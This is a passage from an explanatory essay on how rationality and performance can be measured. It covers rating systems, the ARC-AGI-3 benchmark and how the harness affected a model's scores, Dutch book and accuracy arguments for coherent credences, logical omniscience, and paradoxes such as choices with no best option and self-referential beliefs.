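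Two players can have equal ratings whether they play perfectly or badly. Two adults who understand noughts and crosses will play perfectly and draw every game, so their ratings will be equal. Two chess beginners who beat each other equally often will also have equal ratings, even though they both play badly.

To measure a player's distance from perfect play, we need a way to check the moves themselves, which we have for some games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Computers have also worked out the correct result for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so we can count a grandmaster's mistakes in those endings. Nobody can yet do this for a whole game of chess or Go. Professional Go players who had guessed their distance from perfect play had to raise their guess after playing the program AlphaGo.

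A group may also have no clear order even when each member has a single rating. Suppose A beats B in ten games out of eleven, B beats C just as often, and C beats A just as often. All three have the same total score, so they get equal ratings, and the formula wrongly predicts that each pair is evenly matched. Strong chess players rarely form such a circle. It arises more easily when we compare people by who does better in most school subjects. With three subjects, A may beat B in two, B may beat C in two, and C may beat A in two.

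### People as the standard for machines

A test can compare machines with people. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games in which the player sees a grid of coloured squares and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by how many moves a player needs in a game it hasn't seen before.

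Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by their number of moves and used the upper median (third place if four or five people finished) as the human baseline. If the baseline is h moves and a machine takes a moves, the machine scores (h/a)² for that level, so a machine that takes twice as many moves gets 25% and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. A machine that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for weaker levels in the same game but can't raise its score for the game above 100%.

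The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people solved each game, not necessarily that anyone solved them all. People who failed a level have no effect on its baseline, so the baseline is closer to the performance of a fairly efficient person among those who succeeded than to that of the average person. If only two or three of the ten testers could finish a game, a typical tester would score well below 100% on it. In the paper's example of a game with five levels, someone who fails the last one can score at most two-thirds.

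The choice of games favours people too. The foundation sent a game back to its designer if fewer than two people could solve it, so the collection leaves out games that people find impossible. That is reasonable for a test of whether machines can match human learning, but choosing games that machines find easy could rank the same people and machines in a different order.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model played the same games both times but with a different harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning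 from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the other harness. At the setting where it scored 99.9% with the other harness, it scored 54.8% with the Standard one. The gap is large at both settings, so most of it comes from what the model could retain between moves.

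When we compare Astra with other models, we should use scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% with that harness and Sol's 7.8%.

Astra's higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with people's, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a few moves earlier, and a model that loses its reasoning between moves cannot. But people are born with their memory, whereas engineers designed Astra's. ARC Prize thinks a future machine with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It will now publish both scores.

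With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says Astra has effectively reached human parity on the test. The foundation does not claim that this makes Astra a general intelligence. It defines general intelligence by the skills humans can acquire, though people dispute whether humans are themselves general.

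Counting something other than moves, such as cost, can reverse the ranking. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55 games in the set. Reasoning steps don't count as moves, so the move count doesn't limit how long a machine can think before making one.

A score of 99.9% also doesn't measure how close a model is to perfect play. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an "optimal playthrough", an estimate of the fewest moves needed by someone who already understands the game, but the score doesn't use it. A model that needed half as many moves as Astra could score at most 0.1 percentage points higher.

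### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoning

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that the rules of good reasoning depend on the people we are ranking. Psychologists had by then collected many errors like those of Eddy's physicians. Some had concluded that people are not built to reason well about probability, but Cohen argued that no experiment could show this.

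Cohen's argument starts with the source of the rules of reasoning. We can't justify the basic rules of logic or probability by experiment, and we can't prove them without using other rules. Cohen thought we must finally rely on people's carefully considered intuitions about particular inferences, which a theory of correct reasoning puts in order. A psychologist's theory of people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen called their competence, has to start from the same intuitions. Cohen concluded that the two theories will agree, so ordinary people's competence can't be irrational.

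Cohen compared reasoning with grammar. English speakers make slips when they are tired or lose track of a long sentence. But a linguist who claimed that all native speakers had the wrong grammar would have misunderstood the subject, because those speakers' considered judgements are what a grammar has to explain.

Cohen allowed that people sometimes reason incorrectly because they fall for illusions, make slips or lack training. He also thought that experimenters sometimes applied the wrong rule or misapplied the right one. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage later found that physicians do far better with frequencies than with percentages, which gives Cohen some support.

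Cohen's treatment of base rates is less convincing. He imagined a patient who has one of two diseases, A or B. A is 19 times as common, and a test that is right 80% of the time indicates B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the patient has B is only 4/23, or about 17%. Cohen argued that an administrator should care about the base rate, but that a patient who wants to survive may ignore it and accept treatment for B. Among 1,000 such patients, 950 would have A and 50 would have B. The test would indicate B for 190 of those with A and 40 of those with B. If all 230 accepted treatment for B, 190 would get the wrong treatment. A patient who knows nothing else about her own case has no reason to expect to be among the other 40.

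Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already raised a more general difficulty in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). Many people think that a roulette wheel is more likely to land on black after a run of reds. Some of them would probably keep this belief after careful thought, and would accept the general rule behind it. If considered intuitions set the standard for correct reasoning, the gambler's fallacy would be correct reasoning for these people. Stich and Nisbett concluded from this that the standard is wrong, and suggested that we should defer to experts' considered judgements instead.

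Cohen could answer that the gamblers have not thought the matter through, since they also believe that past spins don't affect the next one. This reply has some force, but it makes his claim much weaker. If thinking a case through includes learning probability theory and looking at the results of many spins, most people have never done it, and their present intuitions may be systematically wrong, as the psychologists said.

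Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000) that, on many of the disputed problems, people with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to give the answer the experimenters counted as correct. That is hard to explain if the experimenters were using the wrong rule, because better reasoners should then have been more likely to reject it. But it doesn't settle whether the rule is right, since the same schooling may teach people both to do well on tests and to accept the textbook rule. The pattern also disappeared or reversed on a few problems.

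Cohen was probably right that we can't justify our most basic rules of reasoning without relying on some human judgements. But a majority could still be wrong about a particular kind of problem, because people who accept the basic rules can use them to correct their other judgements.

### What a ranking can establish

A ranking can show who did better on given tasks under given conditions. It can also show that a level of performance is possible, because somebody has reached it. Astra's results in September 2026 showed that a player new to these games could use half as many moves as the human baseline, which one could have doubted before then.

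The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, distinguishes "better than all humans" from "optimal" because a machine might beat every human at some task and still be far from the best possible performance. At noughts and crosses, however, even the best possible machine can only draw with a careful person, since both play perfectly.

Comparing people's answers can reveal errors even when we don't know the right answer. If one doctor says 20% and another says 75% about the same patient on the same evidence, and the evidence supports only one figure, at least one of them is wrong by 27.5 percentage points or more. But comparison can miss an error that people share. Eddy's physicians nearly all agreed, and we know they were wrong only because we can work out the answer independently.

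## Comparison with ideal inference

Under the ideal standard, we check everything a person believes against rules of inference, as we checked the physicians' answers against Bayes' theorem. We don't need to compare the person with anyone else.

### What the ideal reasoner has to do

Philosophers disagree about the full list of rules that the ideal reasoner follows, but most versions include three. The first is that her credences must be coherent. The second, called conditionalization, covers learning. When she learns E, her new credence in any hypothesis H must equal her old credence in H given E:

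P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

This is the rule we used for the mammogram, where a doctor who starts at 1% must move to 7.8% after a positive test. The third rule, logical omniscience, requires certainty in every logical truth. It follows from coherence, but philosophers usually discuss it separately because it is much harder to satisfy than the rest.

The ideal reasoner doesn't have to know everything. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr argues that a rule requiring us to believe every truth would defeat itself. Suppose a patient has cancer, but the doctor is unsure whether the patient has it. The rule would require the doctor to believe both of these truths. But once the doctor believes that the patient has cancer, it is no longer true that the doctor is unsure.

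### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that credences should obey the laws of probability, and philosophers still use their argument. If someone's credences are incoherent, a bookmaker can offer him bets that he considers fair but that together lose him money whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

Suppose a man has a credence of 0.65 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.65 that it won't. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 65 cents to him, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.30. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he loses 30 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.35, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from him for 70 cents and collect $1. He avoids a certain loss only if the two credences add to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points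 out that each bet in a Dutch book has an expected value of zero by the person's own credences. The certain loss appears only when we add the bets together.

A similar argument supports conditionalization. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, give an example that we can turn into a story about a cricket match. A woman thinks that there is an 80% chance of rain, made up of a 40% chance that it rains and the match is cancelled and a 40% chance that it rains and the match goes ahead. Given rain, her credence in a cancellation is therefore 50%. But she plans to lower it to 40% if she hears that it is raining. A bookmaker who knows her plan proceeds as follows:

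1. He sells her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the match is cancelled. She pays 40 cents.
2. He sells her a ticket that pays 40 cents if it stays dry. She pays 8 cents, since her credence in dry weather is 20%.
3. If it rains, he buys the first ticket back for 40 cents, which is now her own price for it.

She has paid 48 cents. She gets back 40 cents from the second ticket if it is dry, and 40 cents from the bookmaker if it rains, so she loses 8 cents either way.

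One objection is that people can refuse to bet. Christensen therefore prefers a less literal reading, on which the bets only reveal a conflict in the person's opinions. The man with credences of 0.65 regards each ticket as fairly priced, although the two prices can't both be fair, and his opinions would conflict even if he never placed a bet.

Another argument doesn't involve money. We can score each credence by its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false, and add up the scores. The total is the Brier score, and lower is better. The man's score is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, whatever the weather. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.5, also whatever the weather, so he could have known in advance that they would do better. The philosopher James Joyce and others have shown that, on any reasonable measure of accuracy, every incoherent set of credences scores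 worse than some other set whatever happens, and that this is never true of a coherent set.

### Why no algorithm is logically omniscient

A machine can test whether a statement built with "and", "or" and "not" is logically true by making a table of every way its basic statements could be true or false. First-order logic adds "every" and "some", which make it powerful enough to express most of mathematics. A first-order statement is valid if it is true however we interpret its names and predicates. For example, "If someone admires everyone, then everyone is admired by someone" is valid, and would still be true if we replaced "admires" with "owes money to". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order statement, whether it is valid.

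The proof is easiest to follow with computer programs. No algorithm can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If one could, we could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. For any program, we can write a first-order statement that if a machine starts in this state and follows these rules, it eventually stops. That statement is valid exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could determine whether any first-order statement is valid could therefore also predict which programs stop, which is impossible.

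A machine that lists all possible proofs in order will eventually find a proof of any valid statement. But if it has found none after a year, the statement may be invalid or the proof may just be longer. Such a machine would eventually become certain of each logical truth, whereas the ideal reasoner is certain of all of them from the start.

The result needs one qualification, because an algorithm can be coherent if it is dogmatic enough. A program could be certain that exactly one thing exists and certain of all its properties. The program can easily check whether a statement is true in such a tiny world, and give it a credence of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Its credences are then coherent and it is certain of every logical truth, but it is also certain of a great deal that logic leaves open. To be certain of logical truths and nothing else, it would have to tell valid statements from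 invalid ones, which no algorithm can do. Letting it also be certain of a few basic axioms of arithmetic doesn't help. Coherence would then require a credence of 1 in everything the axioms prove and 0 in everything they refute, and no algorithm can separate those two groups in every case.

### The conjunction fallacy

People also break rules that require almost no computation. By the laws of probability, "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option,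 although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

A bookmaker could exploit a student whose credence is 0.1 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.3 that she is a feminist bank teller. The student would sell the bookmaker a $1 ticket on the first claim for 10 cents and buy a $1 ticket on the second for 30 cents, which leaves him down 20 cents. He can never win this back, because whenever the second ticket pays him $1, he owes $1 on the first. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, he loses another dollar.

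Misreading seems to explain some of the original result but not most of it. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer was reasonable. But when Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57% still chose the conjunction.

The wording of the numbers made a larger difference. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman told students about a health survey of adult men. They asked one group what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. In this group, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. Another group read that the survey covered 100 men and estimated how many fitted each description. Only 25% of them made the same mistake. A student who thinks of 100 men can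 perhaps see that the older heart patients are some of the heart patients. Physicians also did better with the mammogram problem when its figures were given as numbers of people.

The students who gave incoherent percentages were still incoherent by the ideal standard, even though a change of wording would have helped. But the result is evidence against the idea that people lack the rule altogether. Although a quarter of the second group broke the rule even with the easier wording, the other three-quarters followed it, so many in the first group could probably have done so too.

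### What "nearly rational" could mean

If everyone is incoherent, we can use the ideal standard to distinguish between people only if some are closer to it than others. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, argues that an unattainable ideal can still be relevant to us if it lets us make sense of better and worse approximations. He compares a reasoner to a machinist making a cylindrical part. No lathe can cut a perfect cylinder, but we can still use the specification to judge which of two parts is better.

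Closeness is harder to define for credences. Zynda's own method measures how much of a person's set of credences is coherent. He noticed the awkward consequence that someone whose credences are all very slightly wrong scores badly, even though tiny changes would make them coherent.

The alternative is to measure how far a reasoner's credences are from the nearest coherent ones. Suppose A and B each have a credence in *p* and a credence in not-*p* for each of four unrelated questions. A's credences are both 0.65 on the first question and both 0.5 on the other three. B's are both 0.55 on all four. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 throughout, so A has two credences that are 0.15 too high, and B has eight that are 0.05 too high. If we add up the errors, A is 0.30 from coherence and B is 0.40, so A is closer. The Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors,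 is about 0.21 for A and 0.14 for B, so B is closer by that measure.

These distances correspond to different kinds of loss. De Bona and Staffel use the result that the summed distance equals the most a bookmaker can be sure of winning when no ticket pays more than $1. The squared Euclidean distance equals the improvement in Brier score the person could have been sure of.

| Measure | A | B | Closer to coherence |
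|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |
| Sure loss, with tickets of up to $1 | $0.30 | $0.40 | A |
| Euclidean distance | 0.21 | 0.14 | B |
| Sure improvement missed (Brier score) | 0.045 | 0.020 | B |
| Sure loss per dollar of tickets | $0.15 | $0.05 | B |

So A would lose less money to a bookmaker, but B gives up less accuracy. Even when we compare them with the same ideal, we can't say which is closer to being rational until we choose a measure.

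In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel proposes that we first ask what coherence is good for, and then choose a distance measure that tracks how much of that benefit a person gets. If coherence is good because it protects us from certain losses, the measure should match those losses.

A bookmaker can always win more by raising the stakes, so a measure of the losses has to adjust for the size of the bets, and there are several ways to do this. De Bona and Staffel prefer to cap the size of each bet. The main alternative is to divide the loss by the total of all the bets, as in the last row of the table, but that measure reflects only the worst part of someone's credences. Suppose a third person, C, has credences of 0.65 and 0.65 on all four questions. She makes A's mistake four times but still loses 15 cents per dollar, the same as A. With a cap on each bet, she would lose $1.20 and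 A would lose 30 cents, which seems to describe the difference between them better. De Bona and Staffel also cap the whole stake, not just the amount one side could lose, because measures that cap only that amount deal badly with credences in logical truths and contradictions.

This is a good case against one measure, but it doesn't settle the dispute between A and B. C is also worse than A by Euclidean distance, which has its own justification in accuracy. De Bona and Staffel accept that people with other aims may prefer other measures. A and B would each improve on all the measures by moving all their credences steadily towards 0.5, since they would lose less to bookmakers and become more accurate. The measures give conflicting results only when we compare one person with another.

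Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, doubts that protection from bookmakers is what makes credences useful. His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. Joshua's credence in heads is accordingly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. He must choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails and one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he works from his credence in heads alone, he values the first at 3.8 and the second at 4.6, and correctly takes the second. If he first moves to the nearest coherent credences by Euclidean distance, 0.5 for each outcome, no bookmaker can exploit him, but he values the options at 3.5 and 2.5 and wrongly takes the first.

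De Bona and Staffel can answer that someone who knows where his mistake lies should correct it, so Joshua should raise his credence in tails to 0.8. Credences of 0.2 and 0.8 are also just as close to his original ones, by summed distance, as 0.5 and 0.5 are. But this answer doesn't address Konek's more general point that a conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, yet the forecaster's credences are a much better guide to action.

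Babic argues that comparisons between incoherent people depend too much on luck, because updating on what they happen to learn can make them more or less coherent. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 20% chance that her train is late and an 80% chance that it is on time, but gives only 5% to a delay caused by the weather and 5% to a delay for any other reason. Those two probabilities should add up to 20%, so she is 0.10 from coherence by summed distance. If she hears that the train is late and applies the conditionalization formula, each rises to 0.05/0.20, or 25%. They should now add up to 100%, so she is 0.50 from coherence. If she hears that the train is on time, both drop to zero and she becomes perfectly coherent.

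De Bona and Staffel propose that an incoherent person should apply the formula to a coherent set of credences as close as possible to her own. The passenger could plan to give the weather anything from 25% to 75% if the train is late, as long as the other reasons get the rest. She would then be coherent whatever she heard. This tells us how she ought to update, but people who don't update this way will still rise and fall in the ranking by luck.

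### Do rules that nobody can follow apply to us?

Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can". If someone can't save a drowning man, it isn't true that she ought to. Nobody can be logically omniscient, so perhaps it isn't true that anyone ought to be.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, raised a version of this worry in 1967. If a person has to bet on a remote digit of π, the theory requires him to be certain what it is, although working it out might cost more than he could win. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published the same year, Ian Hacking proposed weakening the theory so that a person can treat something as possible until he knows it is false. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit can then reasonably be unsure of it.

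Christopher Cherniak showed in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) how little computation it takes to exceed our abilities. With 138 unrelated beliefs, a table of all the combinations of true and false has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Cherniak calculated that a computer checking each line in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish in 20 billion years. Quicker methods exist for many sets of beliefs, but nobody has found one that is quick for all of them, and people have far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak concluded that rationality requires only some of the inferences that logic allows. Alvin Goldman argued in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) that rules for forming beliefs should draw on psychologists' findings about how people's minds work.

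Christensen replies that calling a belief irrational evaluates the belief and doesn't blame the person who holds it. Carr describes patients with somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one's own arm or leg belongs to someone else. They keep the belief even when shown proof, and presumably can't give it up, but it is about as clear a case of irrationality as one could find. If "irrational" applied only to faults that people could correct, we would have to call these patients rational.

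The example works against the simplest form of the objection, but less well against Cherniak, who could say that rationality depends on what people in general can do. Most people can recognise their own legs, but nobody can check 2^138 lines.

Smithies goes further in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*. He holds that our justification for believing a logical truth comes from the logical facts themselves, not from our having understood or proved it. Everyone therefore has justification for being certain of every logical truth, including those nobody will ever prove. Experience and reasoning only affect whether we can use this justification. So the logician who won't bet his house on his theorem lacks a certainty that was available to him in principle. Critics may find it odd that a child has as much justification for an unproved theorem as a mathematician does. Smithies can say that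 the mathematician is far better able to use it, but then most of what we wanted to know in comparing them is about ability.

Carr, like Smithies, keeps a single ranking and changes only the set of options. She imagines Kerry, whose library books are due by 6:00 and who is still an hour away at 5:40. Kerry ought to return the books by 6:00. Given where she is, she also ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These claims don't conflict, because the second leaves out the options Kerry no longer has. In the same way, we ought never to forget our evidence, but if we have forgotten some of it, our credences ought to fit what we remember. For Carr, ideal rationality is the standard we get when we leave out no options on account of human limitations.

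An opponent could accept all this and still find the ideal pointless. Carr discusses the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the highest in the world. The opponent could similarly argue that we don't need the ideal if we only ever compare people who fall far short of it.

Carr thinks that only the standard of perfect rationality is independent of our conventions. We excuse people for limited memory and slow calculation but not for bias or wishful thinking, even though bias and wishful thinking are also nearly universal, and people can improve their memory and calculation with practice. She sees no principled line between the limits that excuse a mistake and those that make it irrational. The example of A and B supports part of her view. Perfect coherence for them is the same on every measure, and the measures differ only in how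 they rank reasoners who fall short of it.

Carr also denies that getting closer to the ideal is always an improvement. She imagines a man who looks at the basic axioms of arithmetic and immediately concludes that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved this theorem in 1770, and an ideal reasoner would be certain of it. The man is therefore closer to the ideal than someone who suspends judgement, but most of us would say that he was guessing. Carr's explanation is that because we need to trust what other people tell us, we have settled on a small set of inferences that we can all check. Someone who uses a valid inference outside that set breaks the convention.

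Even if Carr is right that only the ideal is free of convention, we can't use it to work out how a doctor should answer in ten seconds. For that, we have to decide which of the doctor's limits to treat as fixed. We would probably treat her speed at arithmetic as fixed, but probably not a habit of ignoring base rates.

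## Whether perfect rationality is possible even in principle

The ideal reasoner has none of the doctor's limits. She is logically omniscient, though she still has to work from evidence. It is unclear whether even she could be perfectly rational, because in some situations no choice is best, in others the rules of rationality seem to conflict, and in others two different responses may be equally good.

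### Choices with no best option

The simplest example comes from *The Number Choosing Game* by casebash (2016), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. You name any finite number, receive that much utility, and the game ends. Large numbers take no more time or effort to name than small ones. Naming 1,001 is better than naming 1,000, and every other number can be improved on in the same way. If a perfectly rational player always takes the option with the highest utility, nobody can play this game perfectly, because there is no such option.

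Real players would have a best stopping point, because long numbers take time to say and a player might die before finishing. As casebash accepts, the game therefore shows only that logic alone doesn't guarantee a perfect choice in every possible situation.

Some readers objected to the unlimited utility. Suppose a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, then names 2 if that took one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to her expected utility (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite, although any number she names is finite. The usual axioms for utility exclude such cases. But *The Number Choosing Game* also includes a version with limited utility, in which the player may name any number below 100, and there is still no best choice.

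The difference between the two versions is clearer in a game that awards 1 − 1/*n* for naming the whole number *n*. Naming 10 yields 0.9 and naming 1,000 yields 0.999. Every choice is again worse than the next, but a player can get as close to 1 as she likes. Any number that is at least 1/ε gets her within ε of 1, so a million gets her within a millionth. In the original game, she could always have received a billion more by naming a larger number.

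Both games rank the numbers in the same order, so an ordinal scale can't distinguish them. On an interval scale, someone who names a million in the second game has played almost perfectly. No one can play the first game almost perfectly, because it has no limit to be close to.

Sometimes a series of better and better plans approaches the worst one. In another of casebash's games, you start with 100 units of utility and decide how many times to flip a coin. Each head triples what you have, and any tail loses everything. A plan to flip *n* times has an expected utility of 100 × 1.5^*n*, so every extra flip makes the plan better. With ten flips the expected utility is about 5,767, although the chance of keeping anything is only 1 in 1,024. But a player who plans to flip forever never collects anything.

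One commenter, gjm, replied that the number game shows only that some situations have no optimal act. gjm argued that a rational person need not be defined as someone who always takes the optimal act, and that naming 1,000 is still more rational than naming 2. Another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that mathematicians meet such problems all the time. A standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints can find an optimum, show that no solution meets the constraints, or show that the quantity has no upper limit. A perfect reasoner would recognise that the number game is a problem with no upper limit.

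She would still have to name a number, however. The sequel, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, argues against calling her perfectly rational whichever number she chose. If the only options were 999 and a million, choosing 999 would be plainly irrational. It would be strange if adding options that were all better than a million made 999 a perfect choice.

This is a good reason not to call every choice perfect, but it assumes that a million is a better choice than 999, which is the kind of comparison gjm wanted to keep. So one choice can still be more rational than another. In the original game, "perfectly rational choice" is undefined, just as "greatest possible height" is. In the game that pays 1 − 1/*n*, perfection is unattainable, but we know what it would be worth and can measure how far a player is from it. The player's beliefs may be faultless in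 both games. The problem also can't arise with a finite number of options, because one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Beliefs can run into a different problem. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which Alice is up for promotion. Her boss can tell how confident she is, and he is so insecure that he will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5. Alice knows all this. What should her credence be?

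Let *p* be the statement that she will be promoted. If her credence in *p* is 0.3 and she knows this, she can work out that *p* is true and should be certain of it, but becoming certain would make *p* false. If her credence is 0.5 or more, she can work out that *p* is false, but lowering her credence to 0 would make *p* true. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, calls this kind of case the Probabilistic Liar, after the paradoxical sentence "This sentence is not true."

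Michael Caie showed in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that in such a case nobody can have both coherent credences and good knowledge of what those credences are. He argued that giving up coherence can be rational. We can see why from the Brier scores of Alice's credences in *p* and not-*p*, where lower is better.

| Credence in *p* | Credence in not-*p* | *p* is then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
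| 0.3 | 0.7 | true | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | false | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

The first three rows are coherent. If Alice's credence in *p* is *x* and her credence in not-*p* is 1 − *x*, she scores 2(1 − *x*)² when *x* is below 0.5 and 2*x*² otherwise. Her best coherent score is 0.5, when both credences are 0.5. If she keeps her credence in *p* at 0.5 but raises her credence in not-*p* to 1, the second credence has no error and her score drops to 0.25. No other pair does as well, because her credence in *p* is always at least 0.5 away from the truth.

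This is compatible with the theorem that every incoherent set of credences scores worse than some other set whatever happens, because the theorem holds the facts fixed when it compares scores. The pair (0.5, 1) scores worse than the coherent pair (0.25, 0.75) in that comparison. If *p* is true, the scores are 1.25 and 1.125, and if *p* is false, they are 0.25 and 0.125. But if Alice switched to the second pair, the facts would change. With a credence of 0.25 in *p*, she would get the promotion and score 1.125, whereas with the first pair she scores 0.25. Caie thought she should compare only the scores she would actually get.

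Campbell-Moore rejects this change to the accuracy argument. She shows that, in other cases, it would require people to have negative credences, to be wrong about their own credences, or to give different credences to logically equivalent statements. The recommended credences can also depend on how we measure inaccuracy. She suggests that people should instead use their present credences to judge possible ones. If Alice's credences are 0.5 and 0.5, she treats *p* as equally likely to be true or false. She expects an inaccuracy score of 0.5 from her own pair and 0.75 (the average of 1.25 and 0.25) from the incoherent pair, so she has no reason to change.

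It seems wrong to choose a belief because holding it would make the facts more convenient. But Campbell-Moore's test helps Alice only if she doesn't know her own credence. If she knows it is 0.5, she can deduce that *p* is false, so she can no longer treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

Perhaps, then, a perfectly rational person doesn't have to know her own credences. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even someone who is badly wrong about what she believes need not be open to a sure loss. Alice would need to be only slightly ignorant of her own credence. Suppose she knows that it is within a billionth of 0.5 but thinks it equally likely to be below 0.5 or not. Then she should think it equally likely that she will or won't be promoted, so a credence of 0.5 is coherent.

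However, a reasoner of this kind cannot fully trust itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* considers formal systems that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. If such a system is coherent and knows its probabilities to any finite precision, it must give zero probability to the claim that it is coherent and always has this knowledge.

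Bowen proposes that Alice should suspend judgement. Bowen represents this attitude by a set of credences, so Alice has no single credence to compare with 0.5. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) similarly gives some self-referential sentences a range of probabilities. But a boss could promote Alice according to what is in her set, which Bowen calls a revenge problem. Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate what attitude Alice has. That leads to a further revenge problem about indeterminate attitudes, and Bowen gives the same kind of answer at each level.

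No credence matches the chance it produces because the boss uses a sharp cut-off. If the chance changed continuously with Alice's credence, however steeply, at least one credence would match. In Greaves's own version, for example, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − *x*, where *x* is her credence, so a credence of 0.5 matches the chance exactly. Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument similarly defeats any computable method of prediction by making each event contradict the forecast.

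Alice cannot be perfectly rational if that requires a single precise credence, coherence and exact knowledge of her own mind. The standard is still well defined, since each requirement is clear and we can say which one she fails. If we drop any one requirement, she may be able to meet the other two, but philosophers disagree about which to drop.

### Evidence of one's own unreliability

The logician who wouldn't bet his house on his theorem had made mistakes before. Christensen (2007) argues in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* that even a reasoner who has never made a mistake can face the same doubt about their own reasoning.

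Suppose a logician has coffee with her friend Jocko, then proves a theorem, T, and checks the proof several times. A trusted colleague tells her that Jocko has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to errors in reasoning, and the other 1% are immune. The only symptom people notice is unusually sweaty palms, and hers are sweaty. In fact she is immune and her proof is correct. How confident should she be of T?

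Christensen thinks that it would be highly irrational for her to stay certain. But three ideals of rationality then conflict:

1. *Logic.* Her credences should be coherent, which requires certainty of T.
2. *Evidence.* Her beliefs about matters of fact, including how reliable she is, should fit her evidence.
3. *Integration.* Her confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable she thinks the reasoning behind it was.

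If she lets the evidence about the drug affect her confidence in T, she breaks the first ideal. If she stays certain of T, she breaks the second or the third. Conditionalization can't help, because a coherent reasoner gives T a probability of 1 whatever evidence she receives, including news that she has been drugged.

The problem also extends beyond logical truths. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.1 to not-T and 0.5 to a coin's landing heads. Any credence she then gives to "not-T or heads" breaks a law of probability. Since not-T is impossible, the statement is logically equivalent to "heads", so its credence should be 0.5. But not-T and heads can't both be true, so its credence should also be the sum of theirs, which is 0.6.

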